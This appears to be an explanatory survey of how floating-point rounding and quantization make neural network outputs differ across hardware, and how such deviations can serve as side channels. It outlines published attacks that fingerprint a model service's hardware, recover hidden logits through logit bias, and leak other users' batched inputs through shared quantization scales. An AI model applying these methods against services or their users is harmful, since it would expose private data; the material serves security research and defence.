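# Rounding and quantization errors in neural network inference as side channels

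## Rounding, quantization and what counts as a numerical side channel

Neural network inference means running a trained network on a new input, for example to label an image or generate text from a prompt. This involves a long chain of multiplications and additions. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round nearly every intermediate result, and how they round depends on the processor, the software, and sometimes other data in the same pass. Running the same model twice on the same input can therefore produce slightly different numbers. A difference that comes only from how the computer carried out the arithmetic is a numerical deviation.

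Engineers have mostly treated such deviations as a nuisance for reproducibility. They become a security matter when an observer can use them to learn something the service did not mean to disclose, such as which hardware runs the model, what another customer typed, or a number the service withholds. A deviation that can reveal such information is a numerical side channel.

### Floating-point numbers and their spacing

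Most of these numbers are floating-point numbers, which are written in a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines them as numbers of the form M × 2^(e−p+1), where p is the precision in bits, M is an integer with absolute value at most 2^p − 1, and e is an exponent within a fixed range. Three formats matter for neural networks.

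| Format | Usual short name | Significant bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | FP32 | 24 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00000012 |
| binary16 | FP16 | 11 | about 65,500 | about 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | BF16 | 8 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.0078 |

Google's Brain research group developed BF16. The format keeps the exponent range of binary32 but gives up most of the precision, on the reasoning that a narrow range harms neural networks more than low precision does. BF16 has about three decimal digits of precision, according to Higham's *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), and contains only about 65,000 numbers.

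The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, known as the spacing or ULP (unit in the last place), doubles at every power of two. This is because a format with p significant bits has 2^(p−1) numbers from 1 up to 2, the same count from 2 up to 4, and again from 4 up to 8, while each interval is twice as long as the one before. Higham gives the example of the consecutive BF16 numbers 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048, where the gap is 256 below 65,536 (2^16) and 512 above it.

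The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls into one of these gaps. The default rule in IEEE 754, the floating-point standard since 1985, is to round to the nearest representable number. A result halfway between two neighbours rounds to the one whose M is even. In BF16, 65,792 is the midpoint between 65,536 (128 × 512) and 66,048 (129 × 512), and it rounds down because 128 is even. The error of one rounding is at most half the spacing, and at most 2^−p as a proportion of the result, except for numbers extremely close to zero.

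These guarantees apply to ordinary processors. Boldo and colleagues point out that the specialised cores on machine-learning chips are far from meeting the standard. They add that chip makers often don't document the arithmetic, so outsiders have to work out the rounding behaviour from carefully designed numerical tests.

### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but rounding breaks this rule. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate this with a toy decimal format that keeps one significant digit. It represents whole numbers up to 10 exactly, but only multiples of 10 between 10 and 100. In this format, 7 + 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, so (7 + 4) − 5 = 5. But 4 − 5 gives −1, so 7 + (4 − 5) = 6, which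 happens to be the exact answer.

The same thing happens in the formats that models use. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so adding less than about 0.0039 to 1 leaves it unchanged. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to raise the total to 1.0078125. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves the total at 1. In binary32 both orders give the same result.

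A layer of a neural network consists largely of such sums, often with thousands of terms, and a processor divides each sum among parallel units in whatever arrangement suits its design. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small demonstration on two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this work). The calculation uses two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and amounts to adding 10,000 products, each equal to 0.0001. The exact answer is 1. In binary32, the A100 returns 0.99999994, which is one spacing below 1, and the H100 returns 0.99999905, which is sixteen spacings below.

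*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classical worst-case bound on the error accumulated over n operations, nu/(1 − nu), where u = 2^−p is the largest relative error of a single operation. The bound requires nu to stay below 1, so in pure BF16, where u is 1/256, it fails at 256 operations. In practice, errors partly cancel. If they behave like random errors with mean zero, a bound that grows with the square root of n holds with high probability. Hardware can also reduce the error. Higham describes an Intel design that multiplies BF16 numbers but keeps the running sum in binary32. The deviations are therefore usually small, but bounds of this kind don't guarantee that they are zero, and a side channel may need only a few bits.

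### Quantization

Quantization means storing or computing numbers in a coarser format still, typically 8-bit integers (INT8) or 8-bit floating point (FP8), to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so the software needs a rule for laying a range of real numbers over that grid. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the usual rule for INT8. The scale is the range of the data divided by 255:

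scale = (max − min) / 255

The zero point is the grid position that stands for the real number 0:

zero point = −round(min / scale)

The software then converts each number x to round(x / scale + zero point), setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255. To recover an approximation of x, it subtracts the zero point and multiplies by the scale. Symmetric versions omit the zero point.

Suppose we quantize the vector (−1.0, 0.213, 0.5, 1.55). Its range is 2.55, so the scale is 0.01 and the zero point is 100. The four numbers become 0, 121, 150 and 255, and 0.213 dequantizes to 0.21. If the last entry is 4.1 instead, the range is 5.1, the scale is 0.02 and the zero point is 50. The second entry then becomes 61, which dequantizes to 0.22. The result for the second entry changed, though its original value did not, because a larger number elsewhere in the vector increased the scale.

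*SASQ* (2025), a paper on quantized language models, distinguishes static quantization, which computes its scales offline from calibration data, from dynamic quantization, which computes them during inference. Offline computation is the natural choice for the weights, the numbers fixed by training. The activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network, change with every input, so a dynamic scale usually preserves accuracy better, though it takes some extra time. A dynamic scale also makes the rounding grid depend on the data, so the grid itself contains information about the data. If several users' data share one dynamic scale, one user's input alters the rounding of another's. A later section describes a leak based on this effect.

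### From scores to text

The last layer of a network produces a logit, a raw score, for each possible answer. The possible answers are classes for an image classifier and tokens (words and word fragments) for a language model, which scores its whole vocabulary again for every token it writes. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) gives the example of the pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875), which both produce probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, even someone who knows all the probabilities exactly cannot determine the logits'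 actual values. Some services return a chosen token's log probability, the logarithm of its probability, along with the text.

The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, then draws a token at random with the resulting probabilities. For logits of 30 and 28, a temperature of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring token's probability from 0.88 to 0.98, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.73. Temperature zero means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that the output of both commercial services and open-source inference libraries on a user's own hardware still varies at temperature zero, although greedy decoding should make it repeatable.

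Such small deviations can change the text when candidate tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues list the leading candidates at a point where two greedy BF16 runs on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run then continued from a different word, so the answers could end up very different.

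### Why servers batch requests

A server usually processes several users' requests together in one pass, as a batch. To produce a single token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for one user it then does very little arithmetic with them. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on modelling server performance, describes this stage as memory-bound, meaning that the speed at which data arrive from memory limits it and the arithmetic units have to wait. With a batch, the chip can use each reading of the weights for all the requests.

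Early systems filled a batch and waited until its longest answer was finished. A system called Orca introduced continuous batching, which is now standard practice. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of language-model serving, describes how finished requests leave the batch after every token and waiting ones take their places. The other requests in the batch can therefore change from one token to the next, and the user neither chooses nor sees them. The size of the batch can affect the order of summation, which adds variation that an observer cannot control. Batching also puts different users' data in the same computation, where a careless shared step can let one user's data affect another's results.

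### How a numerical leak differs from a timing or physical one

In computer security, a side channel is any route by which a system leaks a secret through a by-product of its work. Most of the literature concerns the physical machine. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), sorts the leaks from deep-learning hardware into cache, memory, timing, power, electromagnetic and context-switch leakage (the last arises when a shared GPU switches from one program to another). In all of these, the attacker measures how the computation ran, whereas in a numerical side channel the information is in the values the computation returned.

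The cleanest contrast is a timing attack that also starts from an oddity of floating-point arithmetic. Subnormal numbers are values so close to zero that the exponent has reached its minimum and the leading bit is 0. Many processors handle them slowly. Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2015), in *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, report that a multiplication on an Intel Core i7 took 4 clock cycles with normal numbers and more than 200 with a subnormal one. They turned this into an attack on the Firefox browser. A malicious web page loaded a victim's page in a frame, enlarged a single pixel of it, and applied an image filter whose coefficients were all 10^−42, a subnormal number. If the pixel was white, the filter produced subnormal numbers and ran slowly; if it was black, it multiplied by zero and ran fast. The malicious page timed the drawing and so read the pixel. It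 never saw a single product. Had every multiplication taken the same time, the leak would have gone, although all the numbers would have stayed the same. (Browser makers patched later versions of the attack, and the project's page, *Benchmarking Tools*, lists the demonstration code as no longer working on current browsers.)

Andrysco and colleagues also attacked Fuzz, a database that adds random noise to its answers so that they reveal nothing about any one person. They again measured the running time of subnormal arithmetic. Mironov had earlier shown that rounding in Fuzz's noise generator left traces of sensitive data in the least significant bits of the answers. Constant-time arithmetic, which Andrysco and colleagues propose as a remedy for the timing leak, does not by itself remove this information. Removing it requires changing the numbers themselves.

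The observer of a numerical side channel needs only the service's ordinary interface, whereas power and electromagnetic attacks need equipment near the device. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, put a 10-ohm resistor into the supply line of a microcontroller, recorded the current with an oscilloscope, and recovered both a small network's weights and its inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that extracts weights from the radio emissions of an Nvidia GPU. Cache attacks work without physical contact, but the attacker typically needs a program on the same processor to find out which blocks of memory the victim's run has left in the shared cache. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) surveys remote attacks on chatbots, including some that use response times to detect whether a server has already processed the beginning of someone else's prompt and others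 that use the length of network packets.

Routing attacks fall outside the definition even though they work through outputs. In some models, a routing step assigns tokens to specialised sub-networks, and Foerster and colleagues cite attacks in which one user's tokens affect the routing of another's in the same batch. The model then performs a different computation on the victim's or the attacker's tokens, so the difference in outputs does not come from rounding alone.

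### Four conditions for a leak

Most numerical deviations leak nothing. A deviation can leak a secret only if it depends on the secret, it affects something the observer sees, the observer can compare it with a reference, and it can be distinguished from variation unrelated to the secret.

It is sometimes easy to stop numerical errors from depending on a secret. A static quantization scale is the same whatever another user typed, so it cannot leak that user's text, and neither can a dynamic scale that the software computes separately for each token. The dependence is much harder to remove when the secret is the hardware itself, because the chip and its software determine the order of the sums.

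Many deviations also disappear before they reach the observer. Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 75 platforms and found up to 26 different sets of output probabilities for the same input (they call a group of platforms with identical outputs an equivalence class), yet the predicted label rarely changed. Wimbauer and colleagues asked one language model, on three combinations of software and hardware, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on the first, 0.50 on the second and 0.56 on the third. An observer who sees these probabilities can tell the three systems apart, but one who sees only the yes-or-no answer needs more questions to do so.

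To learn anything from a probability of 0.56, an observer needs a reference that shows which system would produce it. Wimbauer and colleagues built 30 reference systems and trained classifiers on the systems' answers, an approach they consider infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Foerster and colleagues run the same model locally with candidate inputs if it is open. If it is closed, they assume that the attacker can fill whole batches with test data through the service itself. Chen and Gong calculate their reference, so they need no second machine. They assume that the arithmetic follows known rounding rules, which lets them work out in advance how each possible value of the hidden number would behave.

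Laboratory tests and real deployments probably differ most in how much unrelated variation affects the output. Random sampling at a temperature above zero changes the text independently of the platform. Batch size and a request's position in the batch also affect the output, so Wimbauer and colleagues held the position fixed in their main experiments. Foerster and colleagues assumed a batch of two, containing the attacker's request and one victim's, and expect larger batches to add noise. An attacker can average out some of this variation with extra queries, but only if the secret stays the same throughout.

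### What the observer gets to see

The interface determines how much of a deviation the observer sees, and the published attacks assume quite different interfaces. The least informative output is a bare label. With ten classes, it carries at most 3.3 bits, and it changes only if the deviation pushes the input across the boundary between two classes. An observer who sees only labels therefore has to look for inputs that lie almost exactly on such a boundary.

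Generating text requires a choice of this kind for every token, so there are many more places where a small numerical difference can decide a near-tie. Most chat services return only text, and Wimbauer and colleagues work from that alone.

The log probability of the top token has many digits, and a small deviation can change it even when no token changes, unless the service rounds it before returning it. Foerster and colleagues assume that this value is available for language models and point out that interfaces such as OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, offer log probabilities.

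Full logits are the most informative because they show the deviation in every score, including any shift common to all of them, which softmax cancels out. Foerster and colleagues assume access to all the logits only for their image classifier, which has ten classes.

This ranking covers what the service returns, but what the observer can send to it can matter just as much. Some interfaces let a user encourage or suppress any token by adding a chosen bias to its logit. Chen and Gong see only the identity of one token per query, which is near the bottom of the ranking, yet with well-chosen biases they recover original logits, which are at the top.

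## Why the same model gives different outputs on different machines

Schlögl and colleagues call inference deterministic if repeated runs on one platform always give the same output, and consistent if all platforms give the same output. A model can be deterministic on each of ten machines and still produce ten different outputs. This is ideal for an observer trying to identify a machine, because each machine's output is stable and distinctive.

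One measure of inconsistency is the number of equivalence classes, which are groups of platforms whose outputs match bit for bit. An observer who sees only one output cannot distinguish between platforms in the same class, so the observer learns more when there are more classes. With 26 classes, one output carries at most 4.7 bits of information about the platform.

The number of classes doesn't show how far apart the outputs are. The study measures this with the remaining precision, which is the number of stored significant bits that match before the first difference. A binary32 number stores 23 of its 24 significant bits (the leading bit is always 1 and needs no storage), so the remaining precision ranges from 0 to 23. For example, 1.5 and its upper neighbour, about 1.5000001, have 22 matching bits. The remaining precision of a vector is the lowest value among its elements. The numbers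 0.5 and 0.49999997 are also neighbours in binary32, but their remaining precision is 0 because every stored bit is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A low value can therefore mean a large deviation or a tiny one that changes the first stored bits.

### Nine processors and three image classifiers

In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) investigated whether such differences could serve as forensic evidence, much as the noise in a photograph can point to a particular camera. They ran three image classifiers on nine machines without GPUs, three on their own premises and six rented from Google and Amazon. The smallest classifier recognised handwritten digits and had two convolutional layers. (A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and adds up the products of weights and pixel values at each position.)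 The other two had 20 and 32 layers and recognised items of clothing and everyday objects.

All nine machines ran the same version of TensorFlow and classified one test image per model. Repeated runs on the same machine always gave the same output. Across machines, the outputs fell into four matching groups for the digit model and six for each of the larger models. Two local Intel machines of closely related generations always matched, and so did two Intel Skylake machines from different cloud providers. The AMD processor matched some Intel machines on the digit model but matched no other machine on the larger models.

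Two machines labelled as Intel Broadwell gave different results on the larger models. The paper points out that the cloud provider may have supplied a newer processor than the label suggests. Another possible explanation is the number of cores, which the paper does not list but which mattered in later work by the same researchers.

Before running a model, the framework prepares a compute plan, the sequence of operations it will use on that machine. TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and small devices, can store a plan and run it on another machine. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme used this to separate the plan's effect from that of the processor's arithmetic. They generated a plan on each of the three local machines and ran every plan on all three. Each plan produced identical results on every machine, but plans from different machines produced different results even on the same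 machine. The one exception was the digit model, for which the two Intel machines' plans gave identical results.

In this experiment, the trace came from the preparation of the plan, not from the arithmetic units. An output may therefore lead an investigator to the wrong computer. If a developer prepares a plan on a laptop and runs it on a server, the server's outputs would carry the laptop's trace.

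The researchers also tested which operations leave the trace. When they replaced the digit model with a network that had no convolutional layers, all nine machines gave the same output. A single convolutional layer with 32 filters left no trace either. Two consecutive layers with one 2-by-2 filter each were enough to separate the Skylake machines from the rest. Using 3-by-3 filters gave three classes, but single 4-by-4 filters gave only two, so the number of classes did not grow steadily with filter size.

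Operations other than convolutions can also leave traces. The experiment used small networks on CPUs, but different GPUs give different results even for a plain matrix multiplication, as Wimbauer and colleagues showed with their 100-by-100 example.

### Seventy-five platforms

The 2023 study by Schlögl and colleagues is much larger, covering 64 platforms that used a CPU and 11 that used an Nvidia GPU. The researchers kept the software the same on every platform by using a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. They tested three networks: a small one with about 59,000 parameters, ResNet18 with 11 million and ResNet50v2 with 25 million. Each network classified three images on every platform.

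Repeating CPU inference on the same platform always gave the same output, but no network gave the same output on all 64 CPU platforms. Grouped by identical outputs, the platforms fell into 3 classes for the small network and 16 for each of the larger ones. The GPUs added 8 to 10 more classes, for a total of up to 26.

In the supplement by Schlögl and colleagues, eight two-core Skylake machines from Google and Amazon, with between 7 and 15 gigabytes of memory, produced matching outputs for every network and image. The outputs therefore carried information about the processor's design but not about the memory or cloud provider. AMD machines with 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores fell into four different classes on ResNet18, although the two AMD generations tested always matched at the same core count.

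### Vector width and core count

Both patterns come from the order of addition. Modern processors have vector instructions, or SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), which apply one operation to several numbers at once. To add x0, x1, x2 and x3 without vector instructions, a program computes ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. In an example from conference slides by Schlögl and colleagues, a vector register holds two numbers, so the processor adds x0 to x2 and x1 to x3 in one step, then adds the two partial sums. The result, (x0 + x2) + (x1 + x3), can round differently. A 256-bit register holds eight binary32 numbers and a 512-bit register holds sixteen, so each width leads to a different arrangement of partial sums.

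To test this explanation, the researchers ran ResNet18 on all the two-core machines available from Google. They recorded the flags with which each processor lists its capabilities, 169 in all. The machines fell into five classes:

- Intel Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge
- Intel Haswell and Broadwell, which add 256-bit vector support
- Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake, which add 512-bit support
- Intel Ice Lake, which adds further 512-bit instructions
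- AMD Rome and Milan

The boundaries between the Intel classes match the changes in vector capabilities exactly. This is only a correlation, since many flags always occur together and the researchers could not attribute each boundary to a single flag. They think general design differences may matter more for AMD. Cascade Lake has special instructions for neural networks that Skylake lacks, yet the two gave the same outputs, presumably because TensorFlow did not use those instructions.

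Core count matters because the software splits a large sum among the cores and then combines their partial results. With more cores, the sum has more parts and the numbers are added in a different order. Intel's *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results* (2025) shows the same effect in a widely used mathematics library. The library has a special mode that guarantees reproducible results, but for most functions only if the number of threads (parallel strands of work) stays the same.

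Adding cores can also remove differences. On ResNet18, machines with the same core count formed five classes of identical output at 2 cores, four at 4 and 8 cores, and three at 16 and 32. The researchers attribute this to each core's smaller share of the work. At 4 cores, the share is too small for Ice Lake to use its extra 512-bit capabilities, so it joins the Skylake class. At 16 cores, the 256-bit instructions also go unused, and all Intel processors newer than Ivy Bridge give the same output.

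This merging depends on the model, however. In the supplement's tables, the cloud machines fall into four classes on ResNet50v2 and three on the small network, at every core count. ResNet50v2's outputs still distinguished Skylake from Broadwell at 32 cores, so an observer cannot assume that large servers are indistinguishable.

### The timing race on GPUs

GPU software can compute a convolution with a direct loop or by rearranging the image into a large matrix and using ordinary matrix multiplication. It can also use Winograd's algorithm, which transforms the image and filter to reduce the number of multiplications, or a Fourier transform, which turns the sliding sum into simple products. All four methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but their rounded results can differ because they add numbers in different orders. The Winograd and Fourier methods also introduce rounding errors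 during their transformations.

No method is the fastest for every layer and every GPU, so TensorFlow chooses one for each layer separately. Shortly before the first inference, it fills a buffer with random numbers, times each available method once, and keeps the fastest. This timing-based selection is the main cause of the GPU differences that Schlögl and colleagues found.

One experiment ran ResNet18 on two graphics cards, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, and traced which convolution method was selected as the fastest at each layer. Both cards used the same methods for the first 15 convolutions. At the sixteenth, they used different variants of matrix multiplication, but the results stayed identical because the variants differ only in whether the rearranged image is stored in memory. For the last three, the RTX 2070 continued with matrix multiplication while the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd,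 and the outputs differed from there on. Each card produced the same output in all 33 runs.

The speed test that selects a method can also pick different ones on the same machine. It runs each method only once, so a brief delay in memory or on the connection between processor and GPU can change the choice when methods are close in speed. In 33 runs of the same model on the same image, a P100 card used six different sequences of methods, which led to four different outputs. The sequences first differed at the second convolution, where the test picked up to three different methods across runs.

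The popular framework PyTorch has an option to run the same kind of race between methods. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), timing noise may cause it to choose different methods on later runs, "even on the same machine". Turning the option off keeps the choice the same across runs but may reduce speed.

### How far an output identifies a GPU

The table in Schlögl and colleagues' supplement does not quite support their statement that every GPU class had exactly one member, so that the deviations could uniquely identify the GPU. On the small network, the 11 platforms fell into eight classes. A GTX 980 matched an M60, and an RTX 2070 matched two machines with T4 cards. The larger networks produced nine or ten classes. On ResNet50v2, only the two T4 machines, one at Amazon and one at Google, shared a class, so each GPU model had a class of its own.

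A more serious problem is that 39 of the 99 GPU outputs (11 platforms, three networks, three images) were not deterministic. The V100 varied in all nine cases and the GTX 1650 in none. The table classifies each GPU by its most frequent output, so "uniquely identified" means that one GPU model's most frequent output differed from those of the others.

An output that a GPU produces only occasionally can still identify it. If no other card ever produces any of the P100's four outputs, any one of them identifies the P100, provided the observer has collected all four in advance. The table lists only each card's most frequent output, so it is hard to tell whether the cards' sets of outputs overlap. The researchers also found that the host computer can influence the race, so a reference collected with the same GPU in a different computer may not match.

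Repeating the query may not help an observer much. In the experiments, each inference ran in a new session, which repeated the speed test used to select a computation method. According to PyTorch, its version keeps using the selected method for the rest of the process. On a server that works this way, an observer who sent a thousand queries would see the result of only one speed test until the server restarted.

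TensorFlow has a setting for reproducible results that uses the first available method instead of the fastest. This makes each GPU's output stable, but different GPUs support different methods, so their outputs can still differ. Turning on the setting therefore makes the hardware easier to identify, because it removes much of the noise that obscures these differences.

### Number formats and layers

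Schlögl and colleagues converted the three networks to half precision (FP16), single precision (binary32) and double precision (64 bits) and ran them on 14 CPU platforms. Judging by the number of classes, greater precision did not consistently make the outputs more alike.

| Network | Classes in half precision | Classes in single precision | Classes in double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 1 | 3 | 2 |
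| ResNet18 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| ResNet50v2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Half precision has so few bits that rounding removes many small differences. It is hard to predict which platforms will fall into the same class. On ResNet18, AMD Rome processors appeared in all three half-precision classes, depending on their core count. Double precision leaves more room for the exact result, because the converted weights use only the upper part of the available bits. The remaining differences mostly correspond to the number of cores.

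A class count treats all differences alike, even those in the last bit. Few differences remain in half precision, but they are large relative to the numbers themselves, which will matter for language models. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because adding integers involves no rounding as long as the total fits. Schlögl and colleagues mention reports that converting a model to fixed-point integers removes all deviations.

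The type of layer also affects how many of the differences between machines reach the output. Many networks follow a convolution with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes any small differences between them. At one point in ResNet18, 95% of the values differed between machines before ReLU and only 38% after it. With the sigmoid function, which compresses all numbers into the range from 0 to 1 instead of setting the negative ones to zero, the share fell only from 94% to 80%. Pooling layers, which condense a patch of neighbouring values into one, can also remove differences.

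Differences can also disappear at one layer and reappear at a later one. In ResNet18, the number of classes dropped once, at an ordinary convolution in the middle of the network, then rose again. In a version with untrained weights, all classes merged into one at some layers and split again later. Agreement at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee agreement at the end, because each later layer performs additions in its own order.

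Larger layers produce larger deviations. In an experiment with single convolutions of a thousand to a hundred million multiplications, the remaining precision fell to 0 as the number of multiplications rose. The number of classes peaked between one and ten million multiplications and then declined.

### From image classifiers to language models

The text-generating part of a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, with few or no convolutions, and usually runs on GPUs. Two other factors make outputs differ there, in place of the vector widths and convolution methods in the image experiments.

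One cause is the matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core. Its order of addition is fixed in the circuit, so software cannot change it. On the A100, a single step adds eight products to a running total. The unit aligns the products' binary points with that of the largest one and cuts off the bits that fall outside a fixed window. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites measurements that put the width of these additions at 24 bits on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. Two GPU generations can therefore produce different results even when they carry out the same instructions in the same order.

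These differences are systematic. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes the arithmetic of eleven GPUs, and *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how GPUs of the A100's generation multiply, align, add and finally round. Researchers who know these rules can reproduce a GPU's result exactly on an ordinary processor.

The other source of differences is the library that divides a large matrix multiplication into pieces for the matrix units. It chooses among many routines, called kernels, based on the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU. Some software also makes this choice by timing several kernels and using the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the same search for the fastest configuration on an A100, an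 L40S and an H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on one GPU changed the result for 1 of the 9.

Language models turn out to be more deterministic than the image classifiers on GPUs. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia GPUs, aiming to let an outside inspector check what an untrusted operator had computed. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same.

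The exceptions came from some routines for models with integer weights. These routines let parallel units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order changes from run to run. Cankaya found this in one routine for a quantized Qwen model, and switching to a different routine for the same weights made the outputs deterministic.

Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also gave exactly the same results. Factories can disable faulty parts of a chip, but all cards of one product have the same number of active units and the same circuits for addition. The deviations therefore identify the product and not the individual card, though this may be enough to show that a provider runs cheaper hardware than it advertises.

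Software also affects a model's outputs. On A100s, Cankaya found no difference between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the internal values of a Qwen model changed by 1 to 5%. The attention backend matters too, and PyTorch does not guarantee that its own backends match bit for bit. In Cankaya's rough ranking, number format and quantization have the largest effect, followed by the attention code, the GPU model, and finally batch size and the division of work among GPUs. An output is therefore evidence of a combination of hardware and software, and an update can move a server into a different class.

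### What happens to the text

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Yuan and colleagues, measured how such differences affect generated text. The 12 test configurations combined two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered mathematics and programming questions with greedy decoding. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

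The table gives results for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and AIME'24 is a set of 30 harder problems from a competition.

| Format | MATH500 problems with differing answers | Average position of the first difference | Standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy | Standard deviation of AIME'24 answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
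| BF16 | 99.6% | token 65 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 86.0% | token 395 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 0 | 0 |

An answer counts as differing if at least two of the 12 configurations produced different tokens. (For FP32, the main text gives 2.2%, but the full table gives 5.8%.) With only 30 problems, a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points, so the accuracy figure is less dramatic than it sounds. On MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. The differences in the text are much more striking than those in the scores. Almost every long answer differed on some configuration, usually starting within the first hundred tokens.

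The formats rank in the opposite order from what one might expect from the class counts for half and single precision. The size of a deviation matters more for the text than the number of classes, because a larger deviation can change the outcome of more near-ties.

Yuan and colleagues also report how much the probability of the top token varied before the texts diverged, which is more useful for judging whether hardware could be identified. For the same model on AIME'24 in BF16, changing only the batch size produced a standard deviation of 0.0025 to 0.0034, depending on the GPUs. Changing the GPU type and count at a fixed batch size produced one of 0.0038 to 0.0042. Batch size, which the observer usually can't see, therefore affected the probabilities almost as much as the hardware did. The variation also tended to be slightly higher on A100s than on L40S cards and slightly lower with larger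 batches. Four L40S cards generally varied more than two, but the reverse was often true for A100s.

Cooper and colleagues calculated how often the hardware changes which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. At each token, the margin g is the difference between the two highest logits. The hardware shifts this margin by Δ, and the token changes if the shift favors the runner-up and exceeds g. They measure both in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 0.1 nats means the leading token is about 10% more likely than the runner-up.

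Most tokens have margins of several nats, but about 1% of them have less than 0.1. For small margins, the share of tokens with a margin below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Since only half of the shifts go in the right direction, the chance of a change at one token is

p ≈ ½ · ρ · |Δ|

and the chance of at least one change in an answer of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

In BF16, the median shift between GPU types was 0.063 nats. With ρ = 0.1, the probability p that a given token changes is about 0.003, so an answer of 200 tokens has a 47% chance of changing and one of 1,000 tokens a 96% chance. These estimates are rough but consistent with measurements across an A100, an L40S and an H100, where between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text in BF16, depending on the model and the task. By the same formula, extra precision makes changes rarer but never eliminates them,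 since a tenfold smaller shift only makes them ten times less likely.

Some differences between runs come from the input rather than from numerical error. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt for one Llama model contains the current date. Experiments that ran past midnight therefore compared different inputs, and up to 38% of the prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone. Anyone who collects reference outputs to identify hardware could make the same mistake.

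### The remedy and what it leaves behind

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for greedy decoding, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights of the matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before use. All calculations run in FP32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and LayerCast needed 34% less memory than full FP32.

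Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on their three GPU types and found different text on at most 0.51% of problems. The underlying numbers still differed almost everywhere, and between the A100 and the L40S the margins agreed bit for bit at only 4% of tokens. This is because the library still added numbers in different orders on different GPUs, and FP32 only made the resulting differences smaller. LayerCast would therefore largely hide the hardware from someone who reads only the text, but an observer who receives log probabilities with enough digits would still see a difference.

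ReproFuse adds the products in a fixed order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. It avoids the matrix units and uses only basic operations for which IEEE 754 prescribes the exact result. In tests on seven matrix multiplications, all three GPUs gave identical bits. With ReproFuse, the text differed on only one problem across all models and tasks.

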